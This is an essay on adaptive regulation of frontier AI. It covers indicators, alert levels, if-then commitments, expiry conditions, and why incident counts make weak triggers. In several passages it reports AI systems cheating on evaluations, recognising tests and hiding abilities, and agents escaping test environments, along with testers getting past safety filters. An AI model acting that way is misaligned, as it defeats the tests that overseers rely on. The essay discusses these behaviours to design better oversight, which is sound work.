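An auditor can find that a developer is breaking its framework, but somebody else has to change the requirements when they no longer fit the models. None of the American state laws requires anyone to revise them when a measurement reaches a particular level, and the drafters of the European code dropped the numerical indicators they had planned. Several researchers have proposed ways to tie the requirements to measurements, and regulators in other fields have tried some of them.

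Suppose a state agency hires testers to attack the filters that stop AI models from helping with biological weapons. By law, if the testers get past the filters in more than 2% of attempts for two quarters in a row, the agency must review its requirements for filters within 90 days. Until it finishes, developers may answer the riskiest biology questions only for verified researchers. Any such design has six parts:

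| Part | In this example | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of attacks that get past the filters | Incidents, near misses, model test scores, overdue safety work |
| Who measures it | Testers hired by the agency | The developer, its auditor or a public institute |
| Alert level | More than 2% for two quarters | A trend, or a set probability that the risk is too high |
| What follows | A review, with a stricter default in the meantime | A review alone, an automatic change, or expiry of the rule |
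| Who decides | The agency | The legislature or the developer |
| Direction | Tighter or looser | Tighter only |

An indicator that automatically changes the law needs to be much more reliable than one that only leads to a review. A false alert wastes some of the agency's time if it leads to a review, but it can cost every developer money if it changes the law.

### Planned adaptive regulation

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that already practised "planned adaptation", in which the government commits in advance to re-examine a rule from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. Of the 32 federal initiatives they collected that reportedly revised rules regularly, only five met this definition.

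McCray and colleagues excluded more than half of the 32 because they could not confirm that the agency had carried them out, or because they involved only minor changes such as new reporting procedures. Six of the excluded cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies gathered evidence or changed rules, but not both. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used one to adjust a rule.

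The five programmes that qualified cover air pollution, aircraft safety, the safety of drugs already on the market, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The air pollution programme is the most developed. By law, EPA must review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. Before policy officials consider whether to change a standard, EPA staff summarise the latest research and outside scientists check the summary. EPA has missed its deadlines and began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. But it has completed reviews for all six pollutants, and it has tightened some standards and relaxed others.

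The reviews also changed what EPA measured. It first limited the total weight of particles in the air, because people worried about visible smoke. When studies linked illness more strongly to small particles, EPA instead limited those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. If the law had only adjusted the original limit by formula, EPA might have kept measuring total weight. An AI regulator would likewise need the power to replace an indicator as well as change its alert level.

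In all five programmes, one group assesses the evidence and another changes the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, but the FAA decides what to do about its recommendations. The board belonged to the same department as the FAA until 1975. Congress separated them after cargo doors on DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused the FAA, the manufacturer and the White House of resisting the board's advice. For AI, one body would run the tests and another would set the requirements.

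McCray and colleagues suggest reasons why such programmes are rare. Agencies have little money for reopening old rules, fear looking indecisive, and find it awkward to enforce a rule that they may soon soften. Companies may prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing. No agency had promoted the idea enthusiastically, and the programmes that exist usually resulted from outside pressure, often from Congress.

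The record since then is no better. Every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, describe progress as slow and blame this partly on a mismatch between the goals of the reviews and the institutions in charge of them. Interest in the idea has nevertheless spread. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records a conference on applying it to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

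A law that only encourages an AI regulator to review its requirements would therefore probably achieve little. An effective law would have to name the body responsible for the review, set a deadline, and let someone go to court if that body missed it.

### From principles to rules

The requirements can also become more specific as knowledge improves. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes high-level principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, from specific rules, such as following a particular test protocol. Developers know exactly how to comply with rules, and regulators can easily enforce them, but rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer, but they are harder to enforce and leave developers less certain of what they must do.

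Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mostly with principles, supervise developers closely, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. As good practice emerges, more requirements should become rules. Some can be rules already, such as a requirement to report certain categories of information about a model. For misuse, they suggest that standards bodies set an objective, such as how well a model must resist attempts to trick it, and leave the method to the developer.

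They state the assumptions behind this advice, including that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If these assumptions are wrong, they think more rules might be better from the start.

The assumption about regulators is the most doubtful. Coglianese and Lazer doubted that regulators could recognise good management, and American meat inspectors mostly lacked the training to do so. Schuett and colleagues propose building regulators' expertise, and suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Until a government pays for that, developers will mostly decide what vague principles mean.

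Their proposal also leaves open when a principle should become a rule. An indicator could be used to decide this. For example, the regulator would have to consider making a test compulsory if three independent teams ran it on the same models and got similar results. Without a condition like this, requirements could stay vague for years, because developers have little reason to ask for stricter ones.

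*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that open-ended standards, which don't specify what information should lead a regulator to act, may on balance be preferable to triggers chosen in advance. AI systems can change abruptly, and the effects can spread quickly to connected systems, so the first sign of trouble may be something nobody thought to measure. But a regulator with complete discretion can also choose to do nothing, and the EPA sometimes needed a court order to make it act even when it had a deadline. A law can reduce both problems by requiring the regulator to act when an indicator reaches its alert level and allowing it to act sooner.

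### If-then commitments and paired indicators

Some developers already tie their safeguards to measurements through "if-then commitments", which specify the safeguard a developer will have in place if a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. Other commitments specify when to test. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, quotes one framework that set a goal of testing for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold.

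*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes this method more exact. It starts with a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk that society will accept. A "key risk indicator" is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work, such as how many users a month trick the model into answering forbidden questions. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one. If the developer can't meet that second threshold, it must stop development until it can.

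In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a set of hacking exercises called Cybench must be protected against theft at "security level 3". This requirement is meant to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

They don't give the calculation behind the example, but invented figures can show how it might work. Suppose the damage could come only from a stolen model. The yearly risk is then the chance that someone steals the model that year, multiplied by the chance that a stolen model causes damage on that scale.

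| Situation | Chance of theft in a year | Chance that a stolen model causes the damage | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, level 3 | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Better hacking tools, level 3 | 8% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Better hacking tools, level 4 | 3% | 25% | 0.75% |

At first, level 3 security is enough. Then criminals get a new program that lets a model carry out long attacks by itself. Campos and colleagues want developers to watch for such changes outside the company, because the model's test score may not reveal them. In this case, the model still scores 60% and the developer still has level 3 security, so the developer complies with a requirement that now allows twice the accepted risk.

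An ordinary if-then commitment would not correct this, because it only selects a safeguard from an existing list, and somebody has to revise that list. Campos and colleagues point out that any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. If the regulator keeps the 1% tolerance and the 60% score, the new requirement is level 4. If level 4 is not yet achievable, the regulator can keep level 3 and lower the score at which developers must stop. At level 3, the chance that a stolen model causes the damage can be no higher than 12.5%, because 8% of 12.5% is 1%. The regulator could also accept a 2% risk, but it would have to do so openly.

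The same calculation can justify a looser requirement. If software companies fixed the weaknesses that these attacks exploit, and the chance of damage fell to 4%, level 3 would leave a risk of only 0.32%. The regulator could then consider whether a cheaper level was enough.

The method's main weakness is the quality of its estimates. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts, for example by asking which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of infecting a large company by ten percentage points, but they admit that links between test scores and real harm are still hard to establish. If the real chance of theft in the first row were 24% instead of 8%, the risk would be 2.4%, and the requirement would have been too weak from the start.

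The tolerance is a political choice as well as a technical one. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it through a democratic process, as the FAA does for aircraft, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until regulators do, they want developers to state their own tolerance publicly. But only a regulator can divide a total risk among competing companies. If five developers each allowed themselves a 1% yearly risk of the same disaster, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 5% a year.

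Developers' actual frameworks are less precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 6% on its control indicators. That developer rated its risks out of 64 before and after safeguards, so it could easily have set a maximum for the score after safeguards.

Developers can also weaken a trigger by changing a few words. *Silent Revision* quotes a threshold that originally covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. The later version covers only a model that "has been used" in this way, so what was a leading indicator now takes effect only after the acceleration has happened.

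The same study found that Anthropic had dropped a trigger based on a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Its announcement gave the new schedule, a risk report every three to six months, but did not mention that the old trigger had been removed. A fixed schedule may be better or worse than the old trigger, depending on how fast the models improve. But outsiders can't debate a change they don't know about, so a law that relies on developers' triggers should require them to list every trigger they change or remove.

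### Expiry conditions and probability triggers

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) borrows an idea from DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, which lists the changes after which a tool must qualify again. The paper proposes that every AI governance document state which events end its validity, when it must be rechecked even if none of them has happened, and who must start that check. It claims that no current AI governance document does all this, and that people treat these documents as permanently valid by default. The European code already comes fairly close in its rules for model reports.

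It is safer for a company's permission to offer a model to expire than for a safety requirement to lapse unless the government renews it. A company that dislikes a requirement gains by delaying its renewal, whereas a company that needs its permission renewed has a strong incentive to supply new evidence quickly. However, if permissions expire, a slow agency could keep a harmless model off the market.

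*The Last Vote* (2025) ties the response to a probability. In its notation, a response begins when P(S ≥ s) ≥ α. Here S is an uncertain score, s is the threshold for that response, and α is the probability that must be reached. It gives one set of values for a new system of governance and another for a mature one:

| Response | New system | Mature system |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 10% chance that S is at least 0.2 | 15% chance that S is at least 0.3 |
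| Regulatory review | 5% chance that S is at least 0.5 | 10% chance that S is at least 0.6 |
| Emergency response | 1% chance that S is at least 0.8 | 5% chance that S is at least 0.75 |

Suppose experts see a 7% chance that the score is above 0.5 and a 4% chance that it is above 0.6. A new system would begin a review, but a mature one would not. This approach lets a regulator act on a small chance of something very serious without waiting for proof.

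However, the values do not fit the accompanying explanation. According to *The Last Vote*, thresholds become more sensitive as institutions mature, but only the emergency threshold falls. The other two rise, and all three responses need a higher probability than before. A regulator that copied these values would respond more slowly to moderate risks as it gained experience.

### Why serious incidents are a weak trigger

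Serious incidents are the most obvious indicator, and laws often change after them. But they are too rare for the yearly count to show reliably whether safety is getting worse.

If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate λ, the chance of exactly k in a year follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Suppose serious AI incidents normally average two a year. Five or more would occur by chance in 5.3% of years, and six or more in 1.7%. A regulator that wants false alerts in fewer than 5% of years must therefore set the alert threshold at six.

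If the true rate then doubles to four a year, the count reaches the alarm level of six in only about 21% of years. On average, the regulator would wait between four and five years for an alarm, and there is a 30% chance of no alarm within five years. If it instead added up incidents over five years and set the alarm at 16, it would detect a doubling 84% of the time, but only after five years of higher risk. AI incidents may also cluster, because one flaw can affect several companies that use the same model, and this would make false alarms more common.

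A record with no incidents is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives roughly 3/n as the highest plausible value of p. For example, if testers attack a filter 300 times and never get through, the filter could still fail 1% of the time. If malicious users made 10,000 similar attempts, about 100 might succeed. By the same reasoning, five years without a disaster are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6 disasters a year, so a few years without one are a poor reason to relax a requirement.

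Near misses and other precursors occur more often, so a change in their rate shows up sooner:

| Indicator | Normal number a year | Alarm at | False alerts | Detects a 50% rise | Detects a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 2 | 6 | 1.7% of years | 8% of years | 21% of years |
| Near misses | 20 | 29 | 3.4% of years | 60% of years | 97% of years |

The improvement is real only if near misses are related to disasters. The number of agents that escape from a test environment might double simply because developers run twice as many agents. The regulator should therefore divide the count by the hours the agents run, as Norway's offshore regulator divides its weighted count by hours worked. It would also need to decide how much weight to give an escape compared with, say, a stolen password.

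A single serious incident should still lead to an investigation, because it can reveal a hazard that nobody had considered. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates individual crashes. An investigation might find that a requirement is inadequate even if the year's total number of incidents is not unusual.

### Test scores as triggers

A regulator can have a test score before a model is released, which is an important advantage over a count of incidents. But the score can depend heavily on how the testers produce it. METR, which tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

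Suppose a law required a stronger safeguard once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, about a working week. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed it would have depended entirely on how testers scored the tasks it cheated on. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting the scoring rules before the test and requiring testers to publish the results under each plausible scoring method. If the results fall on both sides of the threshold, a review makes more sense than an automatic change. The regulator should also track how often models cheat, since a model that gets around a test may get around a safeguard in the same way.

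Test scores also become less informative through saturation, when most models score close to 100%. If every new model solves 95% of the hacking exercises, the score can no longer show which one is the most dangerous. A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a 60% threshold, but not when the model needs the next level of protection. The remedy is to prepare a harder test early. For example, a rule could require the testing body to begin work on a replacement once the best model passes 80%, then run both tests for a year to compare the old and new scores.

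Developers may also game the test. A company that faces extra costs if its model scores above 60% has a reason to test it halfheartedly. Campos and colleagues want testers to try at least as hard as likely attackers would, give the model extra computing time for each task, and aim for the highest score it could plausibly reach. Independent experts would check the method and run their own tests. Keeping some questions secret would also make it harder for a developer to train a model for the test.

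Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave more safely than in ordinary use or hide an ability. Testers can make tests look more like real work and check whether the results change. They can also compare the scores with records of actual use, which Campos and colleagues recommend monitoring after release. If a model refuses every dangerous request in tests but answers many from real users, that difference alone should lead to a review. Because models may hide abilities, a high score for a dangerous ability, if achieved without cheating, is better evidence for tightening a requirement than a low score is for relaxing one.

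Under-reporting affects near misses more than test scores, because the developer usually learns of a near miss first. Drug regulation had a similar problem. McCray and colleagues describe how a doctor who saw a bad reaction had to suspect the drug, question their own choice of treatment and make the effort to report it. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine proposed that the government review all the evidence on each new drug after five years on the market, not just reports of harm, and set up a partnership with industry to fund the studies. An AI regulator could similarly combine developers' reports with evidence they don't control, such as records from cloud providers and reports from companies that the developers' AI agents have attacked. It could also punish concealment severely while treating prompt reports as information rather than grounds for a fine.

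### Automatic change or forced review

Lobbying or a busy agency can't delay an automatic rule, but any error in the indicator goes straight into the law. A forced review lets people ask why the number changed and find out if the indicator itself was wrong, as EPA did when it reviewed its standard for particles. But the review may take years or end without a decision.

A temporary stricter default combines some advantages of automatic changes and regulatory review. When the indicator reaches its alert level, developers must add the extra safeguard until the regulator finishes its review. This gives them a reason to want a quick review, whereas without the default they would benefit from delay. But it also burdens them when the regulator is slow. A law could limit this burden by ending the default after six months unless the regulator publicly gives reasons for extending it.

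In *Adaptive Regulation*, Schrepel (2026) asks whether laws can change without becoming unpredictable. He warns that if officials can alter rules at will, companies lose the legal certainty they need and enforcement may become arbitrary. He examines eight EU digital laws, including the AI Act, against 14 criteria, such as whether the law defines indicators, whether a review is compulsory, and whether the rules can become looser as well as stricter. Nearly all eight require reviews on a fixed schedule, typically every three to five years. Only the Digital Services Act gives regulators close to continuous data from the companies.

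Schrepel favours rules that can be either tightened or loosened. He argues that a law allowing only tightening risks over-regulation, while one allowing only loosening may end up serving the industry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also notes that a computing threshold can become too strict or too loose, and recommends reviewing it at least once a year. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) emphasises that safety rules can themselves do harm, for example by delaying a useful product. But loosening a requirement calls for stronger evidence than tightening one. A regulator can tighten a requirement temporarily in response to a strong warning and reverse the change later if it proves to be a mistake, whereas it may discover that it was wrong to loosen one only after a disaster.

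The law also limits who may make the change. Under the EU's treaties, the Commission can use delegated acts to amend only the "non-essential" parts of a law. Its implementing acts set out how to apply a law but can't amend it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the annexes and the computing threshold, but changing the definition of an AI system would need new legislation.

Regulators may not use their power to revise a rule. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's computing threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. A duty to review the threshold after a set number of models had passed it, say 20, would at least have required a public decision.

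In the United States, a legislature can write an automatic adjustment into a statute, as Congress did when it tied Social Security payments to inflation. If Congress lets a federal agency decide the adjustments instead, it must give the agency a principle to follow, and the agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments. Some state courts have objected to laws that automatically adopt a private body's future standards. A state that used a private test such as Cybench or METR's time horizon would therefore face less legal risk if its own agency formally adopted each new version. This would take longer than automatic adoption, but it would stop a private organisation from changing developers' legal duties by changing its test.

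Some of this could begin without new legislation, because developers can already name an indicator and an alert level in the frameworks that the American state laws require. But such a trigger would update only the developer's own framework, and the developer could later remove the trigger.

Indicators also work only while the basic design of the law makes sense. Schrepel's example is the AI Act, whose first draft, in 2021, sorted AI systems by purpose, such as medical diagnosis or education. This no longer worked after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because one model could diagnose an illness, write a poem and produce software. Adjusting a threshold would not have solved the problem. Legislators instead added a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which they could do fairly easily only because they had not yet adopted the Act. The Act now requires a yearly review of its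 lists of high-risk and prohibited uses, but a review of most of its broader provisions only every four years.
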